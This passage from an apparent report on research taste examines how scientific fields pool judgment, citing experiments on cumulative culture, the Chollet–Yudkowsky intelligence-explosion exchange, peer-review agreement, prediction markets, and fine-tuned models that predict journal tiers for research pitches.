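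This suggests that a bigger field helps its members only if something sorts the work for them. Review articles, journals and supervisors all do some of this sorting. A model trained on every paper in a field has an advantage over any one reader because it doesn't run out of working memory in the same way, but it still needs a way to tell good work from bad.

### Why it can help to keep groups apart

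Too much contact can also reduce variety. *Collective minds* describes a 2016 test of this by Derex and Boyd, in which groups of six people tried to discover chemical compounds in a virtual task. The compounds had three levels, each building on the one below. Some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs and swapped members twice. The groups that split into pairs reached higher levels.

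This is probably because people who see everything the others do soon converge on one approach. Separate pairs find different partial solutions, which they can combine when someone moves between pairs. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* compares this to hunter-gatherers such as the BaYaka, who live in separate camps with occasional exchange. It also cites modelling in which a moderate amount of contact works best, because people need enough to combine their ideas but not so much that their ideas become the same.

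Six people working on an artificial task are a small model of a scientific community, but the result is also relevant to AI. If every copy of a model immediately learns what every other copy has found, the copies resemble the fully connected group. This complete sharing gives the model its lead in experience, but it may not be the best way to produce new ideas. The developer might discover more by letting several sets of copies learn separately for a while and then pooling what they found.

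### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In the 2013 game, someone in the group had to know how to make the complex item, but a group can also make progress on a problem that none of its members understands. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues showed this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), using a wheel that rolled down a sloping track.

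The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each, and participants tried to make it reach the bottom faster. According to the French research organisation CNRS, the wheel goes faster if the weights are close to the axis and accelerates more if its centre of mass is higher. These two factors can conflict, since moving the top spoke's weight outward raises the centre of mass but also puts more mass far from the axis.

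Participants worked in chains of five, with each person receiving the previous person's arrangements and results. The researchers tested their understanding by showing them ten pairs of wheels and asking which wheel in each pair would be faster. The wheels differed in how far the weights were from the axis in five pairs, and in their centre of mass in the other five. The wheels got faster over the generations, but the participants' understanding didn't improve.

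A chain can do this if each person tries a few changes and the next person starts from the fastest wheel so far. The final arrangement then reflects the lessons of many trials, though nobody in the chain could say what they were.

The test of understanding closely resembles a test of research taste, because it asks people to judge between two designs before anyone has tried them. People late in the chain had inherited better wheels but were no better at judging new ones. Similarly, a scientist may inherit her field's best methods without the judgment that would help her choose the next experiment. This result supports the data-volume argument, since it means second-hand experience can improve what people produce more than it improves their taste.

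It also suggests that asking experts for their rules won't recover everything a field has learned. Someone who compared hundreds of wheels with their speeds might find a pattern that no participant had noticed.

Knowledge that nobody can explain is less useful when circumstances change. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes people who have prepared manioc, a root crop, the same way for generations without knowing what each step is for. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that such copying works while conditions stay the same, but that adapting a technique to new materials often requires knowing why it worked. New research always involves changed circumstances, so unexplained habits are likely to be least reliable there.

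Unlike the wheel chains, science passes on explanations as well as methods. A physics student who has learned about moment of inertia and centre of mass could do well on the ten pairs without having touched the wheel. Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that participants had avoided changes that made both acceleration and speed worse, so their understanding was imperfect rather than absent. A later study with the same kind of wheel found that understanding did help people improve it, as *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes.

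Each test of the wheel also produces a clear result within seconds, and everybody in the chain has the same goal. A laboratory adjusting a reaction's temperature to increase the yield works under much the same conditions, but a community deciding which disease mechanism to study for the next ten years gets few results, waits years for them and may disagree about what counts as success. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how techniques improve than about how a field learns to choose good problems.

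### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued against a rapid takeoff in AI on the grounds that human knowledge is collective. In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he disputes the idea that an AI slightly smarter than a person could design a better one, which would design a better one still, until AI far surpassed humans.

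Chollet argues that what a brain can do depends on its surroundings. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no writing and little to learn from. Most human problem-solving ability is now in books, computers, mathematics and institutions, and Chollet calls our brains "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". In his view, no individual could build a superhuman AI, though civilization as a whole might. He concludes that a single AI couldn't build an AI greater than itself either, and would only be one more contributor to civilization's progress.

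If Chollet is right, we can learn little about AI's prospects from the one-career baseline. An AI with better judgment than any one scientist might still be far behind a whole field, which is what produces discoveries.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects mainly to drawing conclusions about AI from humans. He argues that people need large groups to solve hard problems because human brains are small and slow, people communicate through speech, and every newborn has to start learning from scratch. An AI could be larger and faster, and could copy knowledge directly.

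Yudkowsky says that Chollet's conclusion depends on the premise that if civilization has worked hard on a problem, no single agent can get much further on its own. He gives the game of Go as a counterexample. Human players had built up a large body of knowledge about Go, and the first version of AlphaGo started from records of their games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. After playing against itself for three days, it was far better than any human and had beaten what this report calls the field baseline.

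Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat a team of thousands who discussed their moves online with guidance from four chess masters. He takes this as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently, so an AI might not need the computing power of a thousand brains to outdo a thousand people.

The experiments support the first part of Chollet's argument. Groups do preserve skills that most members lack, and chains of people do improve things they don't understand. But his conclusion about AI doesn't follow, because much of the human need for large groups comes from losses in copying. In Henrich's equation, a population needs 616 learners to sustain a skill with α/β = 7. If copying loses nothing (α = 0), the break-even population is less than one. A program can save its best version exactly and return to it after a failed change, so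 it could keep improving alone if it could generate changes and find out which ones helped.

Yudkowsky's Go example is hard to apply to most research because results are easier to get in Go. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself, and the rules determined who had won each one, so it could easily generate its own experience instead of relying on anyone else's. Even a very fast AI would have to wait for a trial to find out whether a drug works.

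*Limits to Learning*, a forum post, similarly argues, in general terms, that data limits intelligence, whatever it runs on. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience to solve a particular problem, but points out that this doesn't show it needs a lot. That is fair, and neither he nor Chollet estimates how much experience research requires.

The answer probably varies between fields. A small machine-learning experiment can take an hour and return a score, so an AI could learn from its own experiments much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games of Go. It couldn't use the same method to learn whether a line of research deserves five years of work. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest where trials are quick and their results clear, and Chollet's where progress depends on slow results from many people.

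The chess game is weaker evidence than Go. It was a single game, and Kasparov had learned from generations of players, so his play also drew on the chess community's knowledge. The game shows that the best individual can beat a badly coordinated crowd. A crowd may do better in other tasks, for example by averaging its members' opinions.

*on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a blog post about the exchange, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains how individuals have changed history. But it sides with "the alarmists" in thinking that people might deploy technology that behaves unpredictably and does great harm. An AI doesn't have to outperform civilization by itself to have large effects.

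Yudkowsky also questions why Chollet emphasises the individual, since a hundred cooperating programs could have the same effect on the world as one large program. His objection is reasonable if the question is whose performance the AI must beat, because a laboratory that wants good experiments has little reason to care how many programs chose them. But the number of programs and the connections between them could affect how good the choices are, as they did for Derex and Boyd's groups of six.

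## How a field pools judgments and spreads its effort

A field can combine its members' opinions on a question, as a grant panel does when it averages scores. Its members can also act on different opinions at the same time, so one laboratory might spend years on an idea that most others would have turned down.

### Why averages do well

Suppose three chemists forecast how much a new catalyst will raise a reaction's yield. They say 14, 17 and 32 percentage points, and the true figure turns out to be 20. Their errors are 6, 3 and 12 points, but their average forecast is 21, which is 1 point off. The first two chemists' underestimates cancel most of the third's overestimate.

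If x̄ is the average of the forecasts xᵢ and θ is the truth, then

(x̄ − θ)² = mean of (xᵢ − θ)² − mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus the spread of their opinions. The chemists' mean squared error is (36 + 9 + 144)/3 = 63. Their spread around the average of 21 is (49 + 16 + 121)/3 = 62, so the squared error of the average is 63 − 62 = 1.

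This equation holds for any set of numbers, so the average forecast can't have a larger squared error than the individual forecasts do on average. But it can still do worse than most of them. If the forecasts are 20, 20 and 50, the average is 30, and two of the three chemists do better.

Averaging also does little when everyone makes the same mistake. If the chemists say 29, 30 and 31, their estimates barely differ, and the average is 10 points off, just like a typical chemist's estimate.

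People who trained in the same departments and read the same papers often make the same mistakes. The formula that discounts the experience of similar AI copies also applies to human judges. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation ρ | 5 judges | 25 judges | 100 judges | Any number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 100 | no limit |
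| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 25 is about as accurate as three independent judges, and adding another 75 people barely helps. Adding someone who makes different mistakes is more useful. Suppose a single researcher's expected squared error is 100, which makes the panel's about 33. A 26th researcher of the same kind would barely change that. An AI model that is no more accurate than one researcher, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the panel's, would reduce it to about 25 if the panel gave the model a quarter of the weight. So a model can improve a panel's decisions without being more accurate than the panel, or even its best member.

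### How well researchers forecast results

Averaging judgments works well on at least one kind of research question. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 treatments, some of which varied the pay. The average forecast was close to the results and beat 96 percent of the individual forecasts.

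The gap between the one-person and panel baselines can therefore be large. A model that forecast better than nine out of ten of these experts could still be less accurate than the average of their forecasts.

Picking the best forecasters by reputation would also have been hard. DellaVigna and Pope found that citations, academic rank, field and experience with the setting did not correlate with accuracy, while effort, confidence and demonstrated ability helped predict it. A company that compares its model with "top researchers" may therefore have chosen the most famous ones rather than the best forecasters.

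Experts as a group were better forecasters than nonexperts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. Choosing experiments is largely a matter of ranking them, so this result is a reason not to assume that expertise always brings good taste. But the treatments concerned everyday motivation, which laypeople have plenty of experience with. Nonexperts would probably do much worse at ranking catalysts.

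### Betting on which studies will replicate

Prediction markets pool opinions by letting people bet. A contract might pay one dollar if a repeat of a published experiment finds the same effect, and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30 percent chance of replication. A trader who thinks the chance is 60 percent has a reason to buy, and buying pushes up the price. People who are more confident tend to bet more, so their opinions carry more weight than they would in a simple average.

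Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on psychology studies that other teams were about to repeat. The markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 71 percent of 41 replications, compared with 58 percent for a survey of the traders before the market opened.

The survey did nearly as well as the market in a later project. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13, or 62 percent, replicated. The market's prediction was 63 percent, and the survey's was 61 percent. Betting may add something to a plain average, but much of the information seems to come from asking many researchers.

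All of these studies had passed peer review at prominent journals, yet researchers as a group could tell many of the reliable ones from the unreliable ones. A field's members therefore know things that its publication decisions don't show. A model that learns only from those decisions would miss this knowledge unless it could detect the same warning signs in the papers.

Forecasting a replication is also easier than much of what research taste involves. The traders could read the original paper, including its methods and sample size, and each question had an answer within months.

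### Why reviewers disagree

Peer reviewers agree with one another surprisingly little. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. In a 2010 meta-analysis by Lutz Bornmann and colleagues, which Gong and colleagues cite, kappa was 0.17 across 48 studies. If two reviewers each recommend half of the papers they see, they would agree on 50 percent of them by chance, and on 58.5 percent with a kappa of 0.17.

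Gong and colleagues also cite work finding that neither career stage nor editorial experience made reviewers more consistent.

Low agreement can come from carelessness, but also from reviewers noticing different things. One may know that the method fails at high temperatures and the other that a rival laboratory has already solved the problem. In both cases, pooling more opinions gives a steadier result. A standard formula estimates how closely one panel's average would match that of another panel of the same size:

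reliability of n reviewers = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two reviewers. If we treat the kappa of 0.17 as a rough stand-in for r, three reviewers have a reliability of 0.38, and twenty have a reliability of 0.80. A journal that consults two or three people is therefore a weak version of the panel baseline. Gong and colleagues argue that a field does much better over decades, because thousands of noisy decisions add up to a fairly consistent ranking of work.

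A reliable panel can still be wrong, since two large panels will agree if their members share a prejudice. Voting can make the problem worse. If 25 reviewers judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of recognising a good proposal, the majority will recognise it 85 percent of the time. But if the proposal is unusual and each reviewer has only a 45 percent chance of recognising its merit, the majority will do so only 31 percent of the time, and its author would do better with a single reviewer.

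Discussion has a similar trade-off. When researchers discuss a proposal before scoring it, they can correct each other's oversights, but their remaining errors become more alike.

### Backing more than one approach

A field has some protection against its majority's mistakes, because researchers who disagree with the majority can still try their own ideas. The philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community may do best when some of its members pursue an approach that everyone considers less promising.

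Suppose ten laboratories want to solve the same problem and can use either of two methods. Method A is better, but extra laboratories soon stop adding much to its chance of success. The table assumes that the two methods succeed or fail independently.

| Laboratories on A | Laboratories on B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 65% | 0% | 65% |
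| 8 | 2 | 64% | 17% | 70% |
| 5 | 5 | 60% | 30% | 72% |

If every laboratory chooses the better method, the field has a 65 percent chance of solving the problem. Moving half of the laboratories to the worse method raises the chance to 72 percent.

Ambition can produce some of this spread without anyone organising it. In a simple example, each method earns one unit of credit if it succeeds, and the laboratories using it share the credit equally. With eight laboratories on A and two on B, each one on A can expect 0.64/8 = 0.080 units and each one on B can expect 0.17/2 = 0.085. If one more laboratory moved to B and raised its chance of success to 22 percent, each of the three there could expect only 0.073, so no laboratory on A has a reason to move. Either laboratory on B would also lose by moving to A. Competition for credit thus keeps two laboratories on the less promising method, although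 the field would do slightly better with five there.

The philosopher Michael Strevens later defended the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argued that because a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, the custom gives scientists suitable incentives to divide the work.

A test of research taste that asks which of two methods is more promising would mark A as correct, and the laboratories working on B would seem to have poor taste. Yet if all ten laboratories followed a model that always answers "A", the field would get a worse result. A comparison between a model and a whole field therefore has to cover how the model would divide the effort, as well as whether it ranks the options correctly.

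### When scientists hear too much from one another

Kevin Zollman used computer models to study how communication affects this kind of diversity. In his models, scientists choose between methods using their own results and those of colleagues they hear from. A community in which everyone hears all the results can give up on the better method after a few unlucky ones, while a community with fewer connections takes longer to agree but is more likely to settle on the better method.

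Suppose a new treatment helps 55 percent of patients and the old one helps 50 percent. A team tries the new treatment on ten people and will abandon it if four or fewer improve. If everyone hears the result and follows the team's decision, the field has about a 26 percent chance of dropping the better treatment. If three teams instead run their own trials without hearing from one another, the chance that all three drop it is below 2 percent. However, this requires more trials, and the field takes longer to agree.

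An experiment by Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, supports the idea. They ran 16 data science competitions and controlled who could see whose solutions. Groups whose networks spread information less efficiently consistently found better solutions, as did the separated pairs in Derex and Boyd's chemistry game.

According to *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025), some studies favour networks that slow information down, while others favour networks that spread it as fast as possible. Less communication is most likely to help when a problem is hard and the first decent solution isn't the best one. A good deal of research fits that description, but not the cases where people only need to learn a fact, such as which reagent is contaminated.

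### Fields grow too cautious

Real fields don't divide up their effort very well. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) analysed millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years. They treated knowledge as a network in which two molecules are linked if they appear in the same article, so a study can either add a link or repeat an existing one. They measured efficiency by how many experiments it took to uncover a given share of the network.

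Rzhetsky and colleagues found that scientists mostly explored the neighbourhood of central, important molecules. This is a reasonable way to start, because many experiments near the centre of a new field reveal something, but later there is less left to find there. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports that the team tested thousands of alternative strategies on a supercomputer. As a field matured, the efficient strategies became riskier and involved looking for links between more distant molecules, whereas actual scientists became more conservative.

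A companion study found that scientists were six times more likely to repeat known links than to look for new ones, a ratio that stayed stable over 25 years. Papers with new links got more citations on average, but not enough to make up for the greater risk, according to the researchers. A young scientist who has to frequently publish will prefer an experiment that journals are likely to accept. James Evans, one of the researchers, told UChicago Medicine that funders could reward whole groups, as Bell Labs did, or support people rather than projects, so that each scientist could spread risk across their own research.

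Yeast biologists show a similar habit. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, studied three decades of discoveries about interactions between yeast genes and proteins. Researchers tended to study important subjects early, which suggests good collective taste, but they also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, and this slowed innovation.

The network measure has limits. Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that it counts the experiments needed to find a certain share of the links now known to exist. A strategy therefore gets no credit for finding a link that is still unknown, and all links count equally, even though one might lead to a cancer drug and another to nothing. Repeating an old result also has some value, as the failed replications in psychology showed.

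Even so, the field baseline is not an ideal standard. A model could allocate effort better than a field does, without any additional facts, just by identifying which areas have too many people in them. A model that learns to imitate the field's choices would also learn its excessive caution.

### When everyone consults the same model

Suppose 25 researchers judge a proposal independently, and each has an expected squared error of 100. Their average has an expected squared error of 4. Each then consults the same AI model, which is as accurate as one researcher and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, and moves halfway towards its answer. Each researcher's expected squared error falls to 50, but the average's rises to 26, because all 25 opinions now share the model's error and averaging doesn't cancel it.

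The damage depends on how independent the researchers were initially. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.3, the panel's expected squared error would be about 33 both before and after they consulted the model. Keeping the model's answer separate and giving it a quarter of the weight, as in the earlier example, would lower the error to about 25.

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, use Henrich's model of cumulative culture to study a related problem. They assume that AI makes learners more accurate, which lowers α, the typical shortfall in copying, and more alike, which lowers β, the spread of results. In their model, α is 20 percent lower and β is 5 percent lower for people who use AI for advice but do the work themselves. Both fall by half for people who let AI do most of the work.

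We can apply these figures to Henrich's equation for a skill with α/β = 7 and 1,000 learners. Without AI, average skill rises by about 0.5β per generation. If everyone lets AI do the work, skill rises by 3.7β in the first generation but only 0.24β per generation after that, because halving both α and β halves the rate of progress. If everyone uses AI only for advice, skill rises by 1.9β in the first generation and 1.5β per generation after that, so it soon overtakes the level reached when AI does the work. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, which used different settings, overtaking took 18 generations.

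Their model also predicts that people will choose the option that is worse for the group. Someone who lets AI do the work gets better results than her neighbours today, so they copy her and the habit spreads. However, the percentages are assumptions, not measurements of AI's effect on people's work.

### Has AI narrowed science?

Some evidence about actual science comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), which *Nature* later accepted. They used a language model to search 41.3 million natural science papers for ones that relied on AI tools. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

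To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues mapped each paper to a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and compared how much of the space batches of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues use the term "lonely crowds" for the many researchers who gathered around the same popular work without building on each other's results.

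The most likely reason is that AI tools need data. Scientists' use of AI on a topic was related to how much data was available, but had almost nothing to do with the topic's popularity or funding. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for example, often have little data, so they may get less attention.

AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, so the 4.63 percent figure measures how AI-assisted work clusters, not how much science as a whole has shrunk. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused the differences. Most of their data also comes from before 2023, when scientists used AI mainly to find patterns in data rather than to ask which project to start. The study is therefore better evidence about tools that favour certain problems than about advisers that recommend them.

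*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that research using AI tends to be more novel and have more impact, though this depends on how scientists use it. The two findings are compatible because a thousand papers could each combine ideas in ways new to the literature and still be about the same few subjects.

Language models seem to repeat themselves when asked for research ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss et al., 2026) cites several studies in which models kept returning to the same familiar concepts, and different models returned to similar ones. The paper attributes this to how models learn. They treat an idea as plausible if it resembles what researchers already write, so asking them for plausible ideas mostly produces ones that existing researchers could have had.

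### Predicting the crowd and avoiding it

If a field's choices depend on who works in it, knowing who works on what should help predict its discoveries. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, tested this with random walks through the literature. A walk might begin with ferroelectricity, a property useful in sensors. It moves to a random paper that mentions the property, then to a random author or material in that paper, then to another paper by that author or about that material, and so on. Working scientists are likely to think of the materials that the walks often reach, through their own experience or their colleagues.

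Sourati and Evans gave their model only literature from before 2001 and had it choose, from about 100,000 compounds, 50 materials for each of three energy-related properties. They then checked which of those materials scientists had reported to have the property by the end of 2018. On average, the model was about twice as precise as an earlier model trained on the text of abstracts. For new uses of existing drugs, it was 43 percent more precise than a comparable model that did not use information about the scientists.

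The new model left out nearly all of the text and kept only the materials, properties and authors. It had less information about the science itself, but it made better predictions because its data included who was working on what.

But a good prediction of this kind shows what scientists will pay attention to, which isn't the same as what deserves attention. In the COVID-19 test, 36 to 38 percent of the drugs and vaccines the model picked entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 percent of those the text-based model picked. In the terms used earlier, this test was verdict-scored, because a drug or vaccine counted as a success if researchers decided to test it, whether or not it worked.

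Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to look for ideas that scientists would miss. *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (2022) describes a single setting, β (unrelated to Henrich's β), that controls the search. At −1 the model suggests whatever is most familiar to experts, and at 1 whatever is least familiar, in both cases regardless of scientific merit. At settings in between, it looks for ideas that make scientific sense but that few researchers are in a position to think of.

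Scientists took longer to reach ideas further from the crowd, if they reached them at all. According to UChicago News' *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows*, these "alien" ideas were also better on average than those humans came up with. Evans thinks this is because scientists get all they can from one approach before trying another. They gain influence when others use their work, so they have reason to stay "close to the pack".

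The claim that the alien ideas are better needs experimental support. For drugs, *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* estimated scientific merit from how similar the proteins associated with a drug are to those associated with a disease. This is a sensible first check, but many drugs that look promising in theory fail in patients.

### Getting variety back

The work on alien ideas suggests that models don't have to keep giving similar answers. A user could give a model different instructions each time, consult several models, or have a program search for neglected ideas.

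Consulting several models may help less than one would expect. When Gong and colleagues trained different models on the same publication record in management, the models agreed at a kappa of 0.50 to 0.60. Agreement within the human panels, including the panel of 48 editors, was only 0.03 to 0.05. Some of the models' agreement must come from being right about the same ideas, so it isn't an exact measure of how often they share errors. But models trained on the same record are unlikely to vary as much in their judgments as a panel of people.

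Deliberate search looks more promising. Artiles and colleagues broke down 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring ideas, such as a training method or a way of measuring performance. There are about 3.4 million ways to combine three of these. One model scored how well each combination fits together, and another scored how likely existing groups of researchers were to think of it. The program then ranked the combinations by

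F = 0.3 × coherence + 0.7 × unavailability

with both scores in standard deviations from the average. A combination that is two deviations more coherent than average, but only averagely surprising, gets 0.6. One that is a single deviation more coherent and two deviations less available gets 1.7, so it ranks higher.

The program and two large models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 300 combinations. The program's choices were more diverse, even when the large models could see all their earlier suggestions and try to avoid repeating them. Human experts rated the program's ideas about as highly as those of the best competitor. Searching for variety directly therefore worked better here than asking a model to be varied, with little loss of quality.

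Artiles and colleagues also built a version using only papers from before 2025 and checked it against papers from 2025. Its top-ranked combinations, less than 1 percent of the total, appeared in those papers about 36 times as often as expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, the best result was about 3 times chance. But this test can only confirm ideas that researchers soon had by themselves, so it can't show whether an idea that no human would have for twenty years is any good.

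People also need a reason to use such tools. A doctoral student who needs a publication in two years may prefer the safe suggestion even if her model offers ten unusual ones. Better prompts don't change this incentive, because she bears the risk of exploring while most of the benefit goes to the field.

A company that runs its own AI researchers, by contrast, keeps the benefits of all their experiments, so it has a reason to try several approaches. It can, for example, assign a tenth of its copies of a model to an approach the model ranks second. A single model could then support as much variety as a field of competing laboratories, or more, if the company can recognise which alternatives are worth trying.

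One could test this skill by giving a model and a group of researchers the same 200 proposals and asking each side to choose 50. The organisers would run all the chosen experiments and count the distinct useful findings on each side. A model that picked 50 versions of one good idea might do very well in pairwise comparisons but would get credit for only one finding in this test.

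## How a model learns a field's judgment from its record

A model that has to pick 50 proposals out of 200 first needs examples of good and bad ideas. A developer could get them by running thousands of experiments, but most fields' journals, citation counts and reviews already provide examples that cost less. A model trained on these learns from the choices of thousands of researchers, which is desirable according to the data-volume argument.

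### From articles to pitches

For their social science models, Gong and colleagues had a separate language model turn published articles into pitches of 120 to 150 words. Each pitch covered the problem, the gap in earlier research, the question, the approach and the claimed contribution. The researchers instructed the language model not to improve on the original, so a dull idea should have stayed dull. One pitch describes an experiment on whether recruiters view applicants differently when their résumés list video gaming rather than volleyball.

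To label the management pitches, the team sorted 19 journals into four tiers using its own knowledge of the field, with the *Academy of Management Journal* in the top tier and the *Journal of Managerial Psychology* in the bottom. For the other fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the team checked the nominations against citation figures and established rankings.

The test pitches came from articles that appeared after June 2025. There were 120 in management and 200 in each other field, divided equally among the tiers, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The team fine-tuned three small models for each field, which cost about $80 in fees and took 72 hours on a single specialised chip. The table shows the best fine-tuned model in each field and the best model without fine-tuning.

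| Field | Training pitches | Best tuned model | Best untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0% | 30.0% |

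All 24 tuned models beat their untuned versions, by 35 percentage points on average. The amount of training data doesn't explain the differences between fields. Psychology has fewer than half as many training pitches as economics but scores much higher, while business and finance has many pitches and comes second to last. Gong and colleagues suspect the reason is that some fields have more standardised publishing conventions than others, but they haven't measured this.

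### Editors, junior researchers and models

Only management had human judges. The 48 editors and editorial board members rated eight pitches each, and the 174 junior researchers rated about fifteen each. A majority vote on a pitch counted only if one tier got more votes than any other, so the majority votes cover fewer than 120 pitches.

| Judge | Accuracy | Pitches counted |
|---|---|---|
| Editors, individual average | 36.2% | 120 |
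| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% | 89 |
| Junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% | 120 |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% | 103 |
| Eleven untuned frontier models, average | 31.1% | 120 |
| Best tuned model | 59.2% | 120 |

The models still led on the 89 pitches that remained after dropping ties in the editors' vote, where an average of two tuned models scored 62.9 percent. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic didn't predict editors' accuracy, so no one could have picked out the better editors in advance.

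Gong and colleagues conclude from these results that taste is partly a property of institutions. They think a model can learn the pattern that emerges from thousands of noisy editorial decisions. They use the sociologist Harry Collins's term "collective tacit knowledge" for an understanding that a community's practices contain but no member can fully put into words. The untuned models scored close to chance even with written criteria for novelty and usefulness, which fits the idea that the criteria leave out much of what editors respond to.

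The result shows that a model can predict where an idea will be published much better than individual editors can. However, the "majority of experts" is a weaker baseline than it sounds. With only about three ratings per pitch, it reflects the judgment of a small panel rather than the whole field.

A bigger panel of editors would probably have done better. When the team drew junior panels of the same size as the editors', their majority vote was right only 36.1 percent of the time, compared with 40.8 percent for the full junior panel of about 21 ratings per pitch. The full panel scored nine points higher than the average junior researcher. If pooling helped editors as much, a panel of 21 would reach about 45 percent, still well below the tuned models, but nobody has tested this.

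Half of the editors also finished all eight pitches in about fifteen minutes, or two minutes each, whereas a real referee has the full manuscript and several weeks. Haste alone doesn't seem to explain the editors' scores, since leaving out the ten who spent less than a minute per pitch lowered the majority's accuracy slightly, to 39.7 percent.

The other reason for caution is that the answer key consists of the field's own verdicts, so outperforming the editors doesn't show that the models judge better than the field.

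The editors may still have something to add, since they were right about 13 of the 89 pitches that the two tuned models got wrong. Gong and colleagues calculate that combining the editors with the models would reach 77.5 percent, but only if someone always knew which side to believe. That figure overstates the editors' contribution, because replacing them with random guessers would still give about 72 percent.

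The models' confidence could help with this. Across the eight fields, the tuned models correctly rated 94.6 percent of the pitches in their most confident tenth, but the editors' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. Gong and colleagues therefore propose using the models for triage, with people handling the doubtful cases. Rejecting weak ideas looks safer than promoting strong ones. Of the 16 management pitches the best model called "limited", 14 were limited, but only 24 of the 39 it called "exceptional" were exceptional.

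### Ranking ideas and drawing boundaries

To put an idea in the right tier, a judge has to know both how good it is compared with others and where the field draws the lines between tiers. If a teacher ranks essays perfectly but gives every student a B or better, most of her grades will still differ from the official ones.

Many of the untuned models used the tiers unevenly. Six of the eleven never called any pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of the pitches in one tier. A model that puts nearly every pitch in one tier will score close to 25 percent on a balanced test, even if it can rank the pitches well.

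Gong and colleagues also ran a test that needs no boundaries, in which models had to choose the better of two management pitches. A tuned version of GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 84.3 percent of 300 pairs. The same model without tuning got 76.0 percent, and three newer untuned models got between 74.0 and 78.7 percent.

The two tests have different chance levels, so it helps to ask how far each model got from guessing towards a perfect score:

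share of the distance covered = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On the four-tier test, the tuned GPT-4.1 covered 40 percent of the distance and the untuned GPT-5.2 covered 8 percent. When comparing pairs, they covered 69 and 57 percent. The tuned model's advantage therefore shrinks from fivefold to about 1.2-fold when the models only have to rank. Most of the tuned models' gain in the headline result came from learning where management journals set the cutoffs between tiers.

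The editors probably lost points in the same way. Their agreement on exact tiers was close to zero, but it was 0.31 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. They roughly agreed on which ideas were better but disagreed about where each tier began. Nobody gave the editors pairs to compare, or a few dozen labelled examples to show them the scale, while the tuned models had seen 4,479 labelled examples. A study that did either would give a much better idea of how the editors' taste compares with the models'.

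The boundaries between categories also shift over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015–2020 scored 46.7 percent on the new pitches, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3 percent. The first model rated about 50 percent too many pitches "exceptional", presumably because competition for the top journals had grown since then. Its smaller training set of 3,368 pitches may explain some of the drop. It still beat the editors' vote, so old decisions keep some of their value, which is consistent with taste changing gradually.

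### Shortcuts in the pitches

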